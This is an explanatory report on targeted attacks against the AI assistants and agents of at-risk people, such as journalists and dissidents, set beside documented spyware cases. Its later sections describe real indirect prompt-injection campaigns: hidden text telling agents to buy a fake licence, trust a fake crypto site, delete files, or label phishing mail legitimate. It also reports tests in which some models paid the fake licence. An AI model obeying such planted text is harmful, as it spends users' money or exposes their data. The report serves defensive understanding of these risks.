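# Targeted attacks on the AI systems of people at risk: how realistic are they?

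## Who is at risk, and what counts as an attack on their AI system

A targeted attack on an AI system is an attempt to manipulate the AI that a particular person relies on, in order to spy on, mislead, rob or hurt them. The attacker chooses the victim in advance, whereas most online criminals try many people and exploit whoever is vulnerable. How realistic are targeted attacks when the attacker is a government, or someone else with money and patience, and the victim is a reporter, a dissident or a member of parliament?

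The question has grown more pressing because ordinary people now give AI systems access to their email and money. Meta released a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. A quarter of them use it daily, most often for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI's rival product, Dots, was first available only to customers on more expensive plans. On 2 December the company opened it to anyone paying $20 a month and brought it to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

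Governments already spy on some of the people who might sign up. Some use mercenary spyware, which is phone or computer surveillance software that private companies sell to governments. Its known victims include journalists and opposition politicians. Meta's figure is not broken down by occupation, so we can only guess how many such people have given an agent access to their mailbox, but a group of ten million users probably includes some.

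### Who counts as at risk

Researchers call these people at-risk users. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021), traced the danger to people's work, identity, whereabouts and relationships. An activist or a journalist is at risk because of their work, a woman under a repressive government because of where she lives, and someone who has fled an abusive partner because of that relationship. The version published in 2022 defines at-risk users as people whose circumstances raise their chance of a digital attack, make the harm worse than it would be for others, or both. For example, a stolen calendar can reveal where a woman in hiding will be, while the same theft would only embarrass most people.

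A review of 95 papers, drawn from 6,534 conference papers from 2016 to 2020 with a dozen added by hand, identified ten risk factors across 31 groups of people. Legal and political threats tended to affect a whole population at once, as when the Sudanese government shut off the country's mobile data network in 2019 to hamper activists. Attackers targeted individuals mainly because of a relationship with the victim or the victim's prominence. Both patterns could apply to the same person. In the United States, for instance, people working on national political campaigns faced more risk of individual attack than those on state or local ones.

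Attackers target some people only to reach someone else. They may go after a journalist to find a source, an abuse survivor's children to find the survivor, or a lawyer who defends dissidents to get the clients' secrets from the lawyer's files. This makes the group at risk much larger, because it includes people who have no enemies of their own and no reason to think about security.

The survey's papers focus heavily on Western, especially American, populations, and it appeared before ChatGPT, so it cannot show how attackers treat personal agents. In *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users* (2025), Matthews, Bursztein and colleagues drew on more than nine years of work at Google and concluded that almost anyone could become at risk over time, for example when a post goes viral or a happy relationship turns abusive. The person may not notice the change until an attack has begun. Any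 agent they connected to their accounts before they were at risk stays connected.

Assistants also collect information that an attacker may want. Survivors of partner abuse now discuss their situations with general-purpose chatbots, according to *Same violence, different answer* (2026). AI companies have been slower to consider these users. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a stricter security setting for "higher-risk users" in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Its examples of such users were executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and the setting wasn't available for personal accounts until June.

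### Assistants, agents and embedded systems

An assistant is an AI system that answers a person's requests, often with access to their mail, calendar and files. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Many assistants also store notes about their users between conversations. Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile entries among these notes to affect what the assistant does later.

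A personal agent is an assistant that also acts for its user, for example by browsing, sending mail or buying things. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can both reach a user's emails, logins and calendar events (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). OpenAI gives each Dot a separate computer in the cloud, with a browser, and users can link it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). It keeps working after the user closes the chat, though it asks for approval before sensitive actions. The agent therefore works on a machine that its owner never touches, which matters to anyone who later tries to find out what went wrong.

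An embedded system is a computer inside a device such as a car, a home appliance or an insulin pump. Many contain no AI, but embedded systems are relevant here because some use machine learning to interpret what a camera or microphone picks up, and because people increasingly control them through AI assistants. Google has replaced its older voice assistant with its AI model Gemini on its speakers and displays, and has built Gemini into its cameras, doorbells and home control app. Gemini can now also start household routines in response to what a camera picks up, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*.

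### How a stranger's text can become an order

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's mail, and one message asks the assistant to write the summary as a poem. The assistant might well do so, although a human secretary would see that the request came from a correspondent and not from the boss.

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in content that the system reads for its user, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. The threat to at-risk users is the indirect form, because they have no reason to type hostile instructions into their own assistants.

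The weakness arises because the software joins the user's request and outside content into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model works with), even though the two have different standing. The same layers of the network then process all of it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes the result as the lack of any hard boundary between instructions and data. Developers put markers around outside text and add warnings about it. These are useful, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) they create no hard security boundary, because they are themselves only more input.

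The problem of mixing data with commands is older than AI. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier compared it with the telephone network of the last century, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a person who whistled the right tone could control the switch. AT&T fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, and the new system became standard in the 1980s. Programmers found a similar fix for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command where a web form expects, say, a name. They send the command and the data to the database separately.

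Language models currently have no such separate channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns developers against treating the two problems alike, because the models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. An NCSC official added that there was a good chance nobody would ever properly mitigate prompt injection "in the same way" as SQL injection. TechRadar's headline, *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, omits that comparison, which makes the remark sound more hopeless than it was.

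*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation and enforce no separation between them. It argues that nothing reliably marks where text came from once it is inside the model, that outside text enters the same computation that determines what the model does next, and that no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of wording a single instruction. The theorem still allows for defences that stop most attempts. The paper compares the problem to buffer overflows, in which overlong input ends up running as program code. Engineers needed decades of layered defences, and eventually new programming languages, to contain those.

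According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), cleanly separating instructions from data would probably not be enough, because false data can do damage even if it contains no instructions. If an email contains a wrong address, an agent may send a parcel there even though it follows only its user's instructions.

A planted instruction often fails. The model may ignore it, the product may block the action, or the user may decline to approve it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. This distinction matters when reading reports of hostile text on the web.

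An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning system misreads it, while a person would notice little or nothing wrong. In the textbook example, researchers add a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but an image-recognition program labels it a gibbon with great confidence. The noise has no meaning to anybody, whereas a prompt injection usually carries a message that a person could understand on finding it. Adversarial examples matter mostly for cars, cameras and microphones, where a machine has to interpret the physical world.

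### What is, and is not, an attack on someone's AI

Reports of "AI hacking" mix up four different things. Take a reporter who has given an agent access to her mail.

Someone may spy on the device that runs a person's AI agent or that she uses to reach it. Spyware on her phone can copy her conversations with the agent along with everything else. Some spyware is zero-click, meaning it needs no action by the victim. In these cases the phone's security has failed, but the AI still works as its makers intended.

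An attacker may manipulate a reporter's AI assistant instead of infecting her phone, for example by sending her a message that the agent reads and acts on. Both attacks can end in exfiltration, the sending of a victim's data to the attacker, so the reporter may suffer the same loss. But they leave different traces and call for different protections. If the agent runs on a company's servers, an expert who examines her phone may find no trace of the attack.

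An attacker can also corrupt the model or the service behind the assistant by tampering with it, recruiting an employee or using legal compulsion. According to Warford and colleagues, governments target at-risk groups partly by coercing platforms and telephone companies into bypassing security measures. The victim could do very little about such an attack, since all her own settings might already be correct.

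Finally, the attacker may use AI as a tool, to write a convincing fake email or to sort through intercepted messages. This may well be the most common of the four, but it falls outside this report's question because the victim doesn't need to have an AI system, and nobody has manipulated one.

### Four tests of realism

Whether an attack on a particular person's AI is realistic depends on whether someone wants to carry it out, is able to, and can reach that person, and on whether anyone has seen such an attack happen.

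Whether an attacker wants to target a person's AI system, whether an attack can work in principle, and whether it would succeed against that person are separate questions. A government may badly want a dissident's messages but have no interest in the dissident's assistant, because it can already read the phone. An attack that works in principle may still fail because the intended target uses another product, has connected nothing to the assistant, or reads each approval request carefully. Such failures matter more in targeted attacks than in ordinary crime, because a thief may be content to get into one mailbox in a thousand, while someone after a particular dissident needs that dissident's mailbox.

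Different kinds of evidence bear on different tests. A case record begins when investigators examine a victim's phone, or when the victim receives a threat notification, which is a warning from a company such as Apple or WhatsApp that mercenary spyware appears to have targeted them. The record is strong evidence that someone wanted to attack this person and managed to reach them. But it concerns phones, so applying it to AI assistants is an inference.

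Researchers scan large numbers of web pages for hidden instructions to learn whether people are trying prompt injection outside the laboratory. These scans seldom reveal the intended targets, and finding an instruction on a page does not show that an attack succeeded.

Researchers demonstrate that an attack works by carrying it out on their own accounts or devices, as one team did in 2025 with calendar invitations and Google's Gemini. A demonstration can be very convincing evidence of ability, but it is not evidence of motive. It is only partial evidence of reach, because researchers know how their own accounts are set up and an attacker has to find out.

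If no one has seen a particular attack on an AI assistant happen, that is some evidence that it doesn't happen, but weaker evidence than it would be for spyware. Investigators exposed mercenary spyware largely by examining phones. An assistant that followed a stranger's instructions would leave traces mostly in the records of the company that runs it, which outside investigators cannot see without the company's help.

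## Spyware cases: who has been targeted and how it was proved

Most of what the public knows about government attacks on particular people's devices comes from investigations of mercenary spyware. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has done much of this work by examining the phones of journalists, activists and politicians. Its report *Paragon’s Spyware* lists nine companies, from Gamma Group and Hacking Team in 2012 to Quadream in 2023, whose products the group was the first to find being abused. The Israeli firm Paragon Solutions then became the tenth.

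Spyware cases are the clearest evidence we have of whom governments want to spy on and how much effort they will put into targeting one person. They need careful reading because news reports often blur the difference between attempted and successful phone hacks.

### How investigators establish a case

A case often begins with a threat notification from Apple or WhatsApp. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) describes a notification from Apple as a high-confidence indicator that the recipient was targeted with mercenary spyware. It doesn't establish that the attack worked, and Apple doesn't name the attacker.

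Investigators then examine the phone. Vendors design spyware to hide from the user, but it may leave traces in the operating system's records, such as those of which programs started or crashed. Investigators compare these traces with ones from earlier cases. A match is strong evidence that the attack succeeded, and it usually lets them name the product and sometimes date the infection to within a few weeks. A copy of the spyware is even stronger evidence, because its code can contain the addresses of the servers that control it.

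The method works best on spyware that investigators have seen before. Citizen Lab has published research on NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, since 2016, so it knows what traces Pegasus tends to leave. Spyware from a new or more careful vendor may leave traces that nobody recognises, or no traces at all.

Spyware also has to send stolen data somewhere, so researchers search the internet for servers that a particular vendor appears to have set up. *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries*, a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, identifies eight clusters of servers belonging to customers of Candiru, another Israeli-founded vendor. Recorded Future judged five clusters highly likely to be active, including ones associated with Hungary and Saudi Arabia. Another, linked to Indonesia, was active until November 2024, and the status of the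 remaining two, associated with Azerbaijan, was uncertain. Such evidence is good for identifying the vendor and may suggest which government is the customer, but it seldom identifies a victim unless investigators also have a phone or a network log that recorded contact with one of the servers.

Prosecutors can demand documents from the agencies that buy spyware and question the officials who use it, which no university laboratory can do. Their confirmation is therefore about the best evidence there is, particularly when it embarrasses their own government. But officials have to be willing to investigate, and the suspect is often their own government. In Poland, the national prosecutor's office confirmed in April 2024 that the politician Krzysztof Brejza was a Pegasus victim, according to a post by the Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton that Business2Community reproduced. Citizen Lab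 had published its own forensic finding before the opposition came to power, and the prosecutors' confirmation came afterwards.

Leaked company files are sometimes available too. They can show what a vendor offers its customers, but usually not whom those customers attacked.

### Serbia: a student, a rector and a prosecutor

A member of Serbia's student-led protest movement, which grew out of anti-corruption protests in November 2024, received an Apple threat notification. Citizen Lab then analysed the person's iPhone with the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026), published on 2 September, confirmed that the phone had been infected with Pegasus. The high-confidence traces date from between December 2025 and January 2026, and there may have been other infections that left no traces.

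The attacker used a zero-click flaw that Citizen Lab believes was in iMessage, Apple's messaging service. Apple has since fixed it. The student would have seen no sign of the attack. Pegasus gives its operator complete access to a phone, including notes, pictures and encrypted messages, and can secretly turn on the microphone and camera.

SHARE also documented at least 14 people in the student movement and civil society, as well as an opposition member of parliament, who had recently received Apple notifications. Citizen Lab later counted "at least 14" people targeted in Serbia in 2026, so the total may include the student. SHARE noted that the timing coincided with the run-up to local elections on 29 March 2026.

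On 19 October, Citizen Lab announced with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a well-known supporter of the students. The same report covers Rade Bajić, who as a prosecutor had investigated official corruption in a failed Belgrade project. Bajić had received an Apple notification, but Citizen Lab reported no confirmed infection. Serbia therefore has two forensically confirmed cases, and a larger group of people whom somebody almost certainly tried to hack.

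The Serbian state is the obvious suspect because NSO says it sells only to governments, and Citizen Lab describes the spyware as part of broader state repression. But traces on a phone show that Pegasus was used, not which agency used it, so the case against the Serbian authorities rests mostly on the choice of targets and the timing. This evidence is fairly persuasive. A foreign government might want to read a Belgrade student's messages before local elections, but it would have no obvious reason to also target a prosecutor who had looked into a failed building project.

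### Al Jazeera: spyware in an advertisement

When someone opens a web page or an app, companies often bid in a split-second auction to show them an advertisement. The system gives bidders many details about the device, sometimes including its precise location, so a buyer can bid to reach one specific person. An advertisement can also contain code that runs while it is on the screen. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* that the attack on Al Jazeera relied on both of these ordinary features.

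Discover-Tech, an Israeli firm that presented itself as a normal advertising business, bought the advertisements. According to Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (15 October 2026), the firm helped spyware vendors track and hack devices around the world, and devices at Al Jazeera, the Qatar-based news network, were infected with Candiru's spyware this way. The victims did not have to click on anything. Citizen Lab describes this as the first public confirmation of zero-click mercenary spyware delivered through targeted advertisements.

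The evidence is unusually good, partly because the victim was a large organisation. Ahmed Eldin, a former Al Jazeera journalist, writes that the network's security team noticed the intrusion, called in Citizen Lab and handed over its logs (Eldin (2026), in *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera’s Computers*). According to Rijo, the logs repeatedly show a device contacting Discover-Tech's servers, then a Candiru server that checked whether the device was a suitable target, and then a Candiru server of the kind that controls infected machines. Investigators also recovered a Windows file from one compromised device. The server addresses in it matched those that Citizen Lab already associated with Candiru, and the researchers compared the file with a Candiru attack they had captured in 2021.

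Citizen Lab labels some of its wider claims as inferences. It assesses that serving spyware vendors "appears" to be Discover-Tech's main purpose, and that Candiru profiled the millions of people whom the advertisements sent to certain web addresses. It also infers which users of Discover-Tech's software belonged to which spyware company. These inferences seem reasonable, but they are less well supported than the findings based on the file and the logs.

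The number of infected devices is uncertain. Nearly every account gives the figure 45, but they disagree on what it counts. *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (Heer, 2026) quotes a CBC News report that the spyware infected at least 45 of the network's devices in 2024 and 2025. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) refers to infected devices belonging to at least 45 journalists. But *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 45 as the number of devices targeted and adds that this is not a count of confirmed infections. The headline of *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2026) also uses the number for targeting, and the article's text mentions infected devices without saying how many.

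The confusion may arise because a Candiru server checked each device before infection, so a device could appear in the logs as a target without ever receiving the spyware. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) states with high confidence that devices at Al Jazeera "were targeted and infected". The safest reading is that the attackers targeted at least 45 devices and infected some of them, possibly all. Knowing the exact number would add little here, since even one infected newsroom computer can expose many sources.

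Most people who saw the advertisements received no attack code, according to EconoTimes. Citizen Lab found nearly four billion of Discover-Tech's bidding records from March to June 2026 on a server that anyone could read. The records include almost 200,000 websites and apps. Discover-Tech's advertisements also appeared on networks belonging to NATO, and the advertising security company Confiant found signs of them at the US Department of Defense and the International Criminal Court. The presence of the advertisements doesn't mean that anyone hacked those institutions, and Smalley points out that Citizen Lab's report did not state how many officials' devices the attackers had compromised.

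In an operation like this, the companies collect information about millions of people to find the few a customer has named. Someone who has never done anything to interest a government may therefore be in the same database as a journalist under attack, and will probably lose some privacy even if the spyware is never used against them.

Citizen Lab attributes the attack with high confidence to Candiru, an Israeli company. This doesn't show that the customer was Israeli, because Recorded Future's list of Candiru's apparent clients includes some outside Israel. Eldin blames Israel in the title of his article and places the attack in the same years as the deaths of Al Jazeera journalists in Israeli military operations. That might suggest a motive, but it doesn't identify the customer.

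Evidence of the ad-based method had appeared earlier. In December 2025, Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* described leaked files from Intellexa, the alliance of companies that sells the spyware Predator. Amnesty's technologists concluded with high confidence that the files were genuine, because they closely matched forensic evidence that Amnesty had never published. According to CyberInsider, the files describe a product called Aladdin that infects a phone when its owner merely views an advertisement. The leak established that a vendor had the product, or at least a design for it, but not that anyone had used it. Ten months later, the Al Jazeera investigation established that somebody had used such a product, from a different vendor, on real people.

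Citizen Lab found that Discover-Tech's shareholders between 2020 and 2026 included a company with links to Sara Hamou, who had managed Intellexa's corporate network. A Greek court sentenced her to eight years in prison for her part in a spyware scandal, and her appeal is pending. The mercenary spyware industry seems to consist of fairly few people who reappear under new company names.

### Italy: a year of doubt about one phone

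Paragon sells spyware called Graphite, which reportedly gives access to the messaging apps on a phone rather than control of the whole device. The company has tried to distinguish itself from notorious competitors such as NSO, but its Italian cases made that distinction harder to believe.

In 2025, WhatsApp warned the journalist Francesco Cancellato of a suspected spyware attack. Citizen Lab reported that Apple warned a group of iPhone users, including two journalists, on 29 April that year. Citizen Lab later tied the attacks on both of these journalists to Graphite spyware.

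Cancellato's case took longer to settle. Citizen Lab's forensic analysis found that someone had targeted his phone with Graphite, a weaker finding than infection, and earlier official investigations in Italy did not publicly confirm a hack. Italian prosecutors confirmed it in March 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). Scott-Railton said that this "makes it impossible to dismiss" the case, and asked why the previous inquiries had not reached the same conclusion.

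Investigators may have missed the hack at first because they looked at the wrong records or because the agencies involved were not forthcoming. Either way, anyone who took the earlier official findings to mean that nobody hacked Cancellato would have been wrong. The confirmation is strong evidence that the hack happened, but it does not establish who ordered it.

### Other victims and other methods

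Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek politician, was hacked with Pegasus while serving on the European Parliament's PEGA committee, which investigated abuses of Pegasus and similar spyware in Europe. Citizen Lab established this by forensic analysis of his device and concluded that the attackers could have accessed confidential documents and the committee's deliberations. The attackers may have had no particular interest in Kouloglou himself and hacked his phone to learn about the committee's work, just as someone might hack a lawyer's phone to get at the clients.

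Governments can also break into phones in their physical possession. Russian authorities accessed the phone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov with Cellebrite's forensic extraction tools, which police forces use to copy data from phones. Citizen Lab found traces of this on the phone, and a document from the Russian authorities themselves confirmed it. Because the two sources agree, this is one of the best-documented cases, although it involved no mercenary spyware in the usual sense.

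Attackers do not always need special software. In May 2025 an attacker posed as a US State Department employee and persuaded Keir Giles, an expert on Russian military operations, to create passwords for his email accounts and hand them over. These passwords bypassed the second login step that would normally have protected the accounts. Google detected and blocked the attack and attributed it to a Russian state-backed operator. Citizen Lab, which had never seen the method before, described the attack as highly sophisticated and personalised.

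This case may be more relevant to AI assistants than the Pegasus cases, because the attacker targeted Giles's accounts rather than his phone, and did so by sending him a plausible story. The evidence came from Google, which could see the intrusion because it runs the mail service. Examining Giles's phone for spyware would presumably have found nothing. Much the same would be true if the attacker had deceived an assistant with access to his mail.

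### What happened to the victims, and what the vendors reply

There is much more public evidence about how attackers got into phones than about what they did with the contents. Pivovarov is the clearest exception, since the authorities extracted his data to aid his prosecution. Scott-Railton wrote that after Citizen Lab published its analysis, Brejza faced harassment and "unrelenting, orchestrated disinformation". The Serbian student has asked to remain anonymous, and Citizen Lab has withheld the exact infection date to protect the student's privacy.

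It is difficult to say how often spyware leads to something worse, such as an arrest or a source losing a job, because only the attacker knows which information came from the phone. If a source loses a job after a journalist's phone is hacked, the source and the journalist may never find out whether the two events were connected.

NSO's standard reply is that governments use its products to fight terrorism and serious crime. It is hard to tell from the public cases how often this is true, because terrorists and drug traffickers rarely take their phones to Citizen Lab. The cases would look much the same whether abuse made up one per cent of all use or half of it. They do count against the idea that vendors reliably prevent abuse, since the targets include a student protester, a university rector and a member of a parliamentary inquiry into spyware, who are unlikely to have been mistaken for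 terrorists.

The Cancellato case also casts doubt on Paragon's claim to be a more ethical vendor. A vendor's intentions may not matter much, because it has limited control over how a government uses equipment it already has. Cellebrite cancelled its contracts with Russian customers, yet Citizen Lab found that the Russian authorities continued to use Cellebrite's tools for political repression.

Candiru and Discover-Tech did not answer Citizen Lab's questions before its deadline, Rijo reported. Citizen Lab had contacted 13 companies, and several others did not reply either. The US Commerce Department blacklisted Candiru in 2021, but the company stayed in business. Israeli media reported in April 2025 that an American company had bought it for $30 million, and it now operates as Integrity Labs.

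The advertising industry reacted more quickly. Google cut off Discover-Tech's access to its advertising exchanges, and the trade body IAB Europe removed the company from its vendor list on 8 October 2026, a week before the report came out. Both had listed it since 2020. The buying platform Beeswax also removed it, and Vungle paused its access pending a review. Al Jazeera condemned the targeting of its staff, and the Committee to Protect Journalists called on Israeli and other authorities to investigate. These measures will inconvenience Discover-Tech, but a similar company with a clean record could presumably apply for the same listings.

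In *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified*, Recorded Future expected recent court rulings in favour of technology companies to encourage more of them to sue spyware vendors. It also expected the vendors to keep using complicated corporate structures to evade sanctions and detection.

### Who is missing from the record

The known cases are a biased sample of the people whom governments hack, because most begin with somebody who received a warning or had a reason to be suspicious. Apple and WhatsApp can warn people only about attacks that they detect, so an attack that neither company notices will rarely lead to an examination of the phone. People who do suspect an attack must then know whom to contact, trust them with the contents of a phone, and agree to publication. Some understandably decline to have their case published.

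This affects which targets appear in the record, as well as how many. Citizen Lab, Amnesty and SHARE work with civil society, so journalists and activists come forward more often than, for example, business executives or minor officials, who may prefer to deal with the matter privately. Countries with an organisation like SHARE will also tend to have more documented cases, so the Serbian findings don't show that Serbia uses spyware more than its neighbours do.

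Evidence also disappears as phones overwrite their logs and people replace their phones. Some spyware is designed to make this worse. According to Recorded Future, Predator leaves minimal evidence on the devices it infects, which makes abuse particularly hard for outsiders to investigate. Al Jazeera's network kept records of what its devices had contacted, an advantage few victims have. A freelance reporter whose laptop received the same advertisement at home would probably have had no such records.

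For these reasons, an examiner who finds nothing can say only that no known traces remain, not that the phone is clean. A negative result is reassuring if the phone is new and the suspected product is familiar, but much less so if the attack may have happened two years ago or the vendor is unknown. A positive result is far more informative, because a match with known spyware is very unlikely to have an innocent explanation.

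This suggests that the published cases understate the number of victims, though nobody knows by how much. We can't use them to estimate the odds that a particular activist will be attacked, because we would need to know how many people governments targeted and how many similar people they did not target. Only the governments and their vendors know the first number.

### What the cases reveal about attacks on AI systems

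The spyware record is strong evidence that governments and their suppliers want to attack particular people at risk, and that they can find and reach them. Their targets included the rector of a university and the staff of an international news network, who had information that someone powerful wanted. The attackers spent money, used flaws that device makers had not yet fixed, and in one case bought their way into the online advertising market, so it is no longer reasonable to doubt that anyone would go to so much trouble over one journalist.

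The cases above also show that targeted attacks on phones, computers and online accounts happen and work. None of the cases involved manipulating an AI system. The attackers broke into a device, copied data from a phone that the authorities held, or deceived a person into giving up passwords. No report in Citizen Lab's recent list of publications describes an attack on an AI assistant either.

The attackers could still have taken data from victims' AI systems. Citizen Lab notes that Pegasus lets an attacker do anything on a phone that its user can do. That would include reading conversations in an AI app or giving instructions to an agent through the victim's account. The agent would treat the attacker as its owner because it couldn't distinguish the two. No investigator has reported an attacker doing this, but a victim could hardly tell if it happened.

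The absence of attacks on AI assistants from these cases is almost no evidence about personal agents, which millions of people have only just begun to use. The attack on Al Jazeera took place in 2024 and 2025, and the Serbian student's infection dates from December 2025 or January 2026, but Meta did not release Muse until September 2026. Months or years also usually pass before an infection is made public. Assistants that could read email were available before Muse, so the cases are some evidence that attackers had found easier ways in.

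## Malicious instructions and stolen AI chats found in real use

Outside the laboratory, researchers have found many instructions written for AI systems in web pages, emails and software. Most are crude, and hardly any seem to be aimed at a particular person.

### Google's scan of the public web

Google's post *AI threats in the wild* (23 April 2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The archive holds mostly static pages from the English-speaking web, including blogs, forums and comments. It lacks most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying.

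The search was difficult because many pages that contain phrases typical of attacks are articles about prompt injection. Google first used software to pick out pages with wording common in known attacks. It then used Gemini, its AI model, to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

Much of what remained was harmless or merely annoying. Some site owners had hidden jokes, such as instructions telling visiting AI systems to change their tone. Others wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Some owners tried to keep AI systems away, including one who tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

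A small number of pages were designed to steal data, but the example Google published was a site author's experiment. Other pages contained instructions for the AI to delete all files on its user's machine. Google thought this unlikely to succeed and attributed most of these pages to individuals who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. It did not see significant numbers of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

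Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the underlying counts, so the number of cases could have risen from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google didn't say whether it adjusted for that. The rise is probably real, but it is weak evidence of how fast the problem is growing.

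Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It argues that until recently attacks were seldom worth the effort, because even a hijacked AI system often failed to do what the attacker wanted. Newer systems are more capable, which makes them more valuable to hijack, and attackers can use AI agents to cut their own costs. The argument is plausible, and the last snapshot was taken more than six months before Meta released Muse.

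Forcepoint, a security company, published similar findings in the same month. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools rather than lone experimenters.

### What security companies have found

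Most of the other figures come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. These companies see traffic that outsiders can't, but they also decide what to count and how to label it.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases of malicious instructions found in real use. Four were meant to make an agent spend money without its user's consent, for instance by signing the user up to a paid plan. Two were meant to delete data, and one of these was also meant to crash the computer. One was meant to obtain a company's contact details. The others included a fake betting site posing as the official one, a spa that wanted only positive reviews, a personal site that told recruitment software its owner was extremely qualified, and a blog that told AI systems to write the same word five million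 times.

Unit 42 also found a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, which contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attack of its kind, and knew of no confirmed case of one working against an ad checker in actual use.

Unit 42 concluded that attackers were actively weaponising prompt injection, while Google looked at fairly similar pages and saw mostly experiments and pranks. Much of the disagreement comes from how they graded the cases. Unit 42 had little information about which attacks succeed, so it graded each one by the harm its author seemed to intend. A one-line request to delete a database therefore counts as "critical", however unlikely any AI is to comply. In Unit 42's wider data, the most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%).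 Unit 42's grades don't measure how likely an attack is to work, which people need to know to judge their own risk.

In July, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One used a website that posed as software documentation. Hidden text told visiting agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories that advertised similar sites. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to treat the imitation as the genuine site.

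Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and no real money, and ran it with 26 different models. Four of them paid for the fake licence: two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models. None of the 26 fell for the fake DeBank site when they could compare it with the real one, though two models each got it wrong in a test with less context. Zscaler described these results as "measurable real-world impact", which overstates what it found in a sandbox experiment. Zscaler reported no confirmed victim. A cryptocurrency wallet used by the first campaign had received money, but in larger amounts than the site charged, so the payments may have come from earlier scams.

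The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a 3 July entry in its database of AI incidents, overstates Zscaler's findings. It refers to unauthorised payments and financial losses, but Zscaler reported payments only in its own test. One website also appears on both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's, so adding up the companies' findings would count some of the same activity twice.

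Something similar happened to a figure from Check Point, another security company. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, reported that the company's detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose roughly fivefold between March and May, approaching 1% of the prompts it observed in May. Attackers who hide instructions in documents or web pages tend to write longer texts than people who type them straight into a chatbot, so Check Point took the rise as a sign that indirect prompt injection was becoming more relevant. A heading on the company's promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, turned this into a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections. But length is only a rough guide, because a user who pastes in a long text to get round a chatbot's safety rules could produce the same signal without anyone attacking them.

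### Email and invitations

Hostile emails and calendar invitations matter more to people at risk than hostile web pages do, because the attacker chooses the address they go to, while a web page reaches whichever agents happen to visit it.

On 30 July, Tarre (2026) reported in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that criminals on closed forums were discussing and selling tools for indirect prompt injection. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, subscriptions start at around $150 a month, and the tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Proofpoint, which sells email security, called the methods "still experimental" and acknowledged that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection came from research and speculation rather than from attacks in real use. It suspects that attackers have had little reason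 to change their habits because deceiving people still works so well.

An email campaign of this kind came to light on 7 October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described an analysis of it by Barracuda, which also sells email security. The sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. Its attachment would lead to malicious software or the theft of a password, and its hidden text could make the recipient's AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. The attacker still needed a person to open the attachment, which the assistant's description was meant to make more likely.

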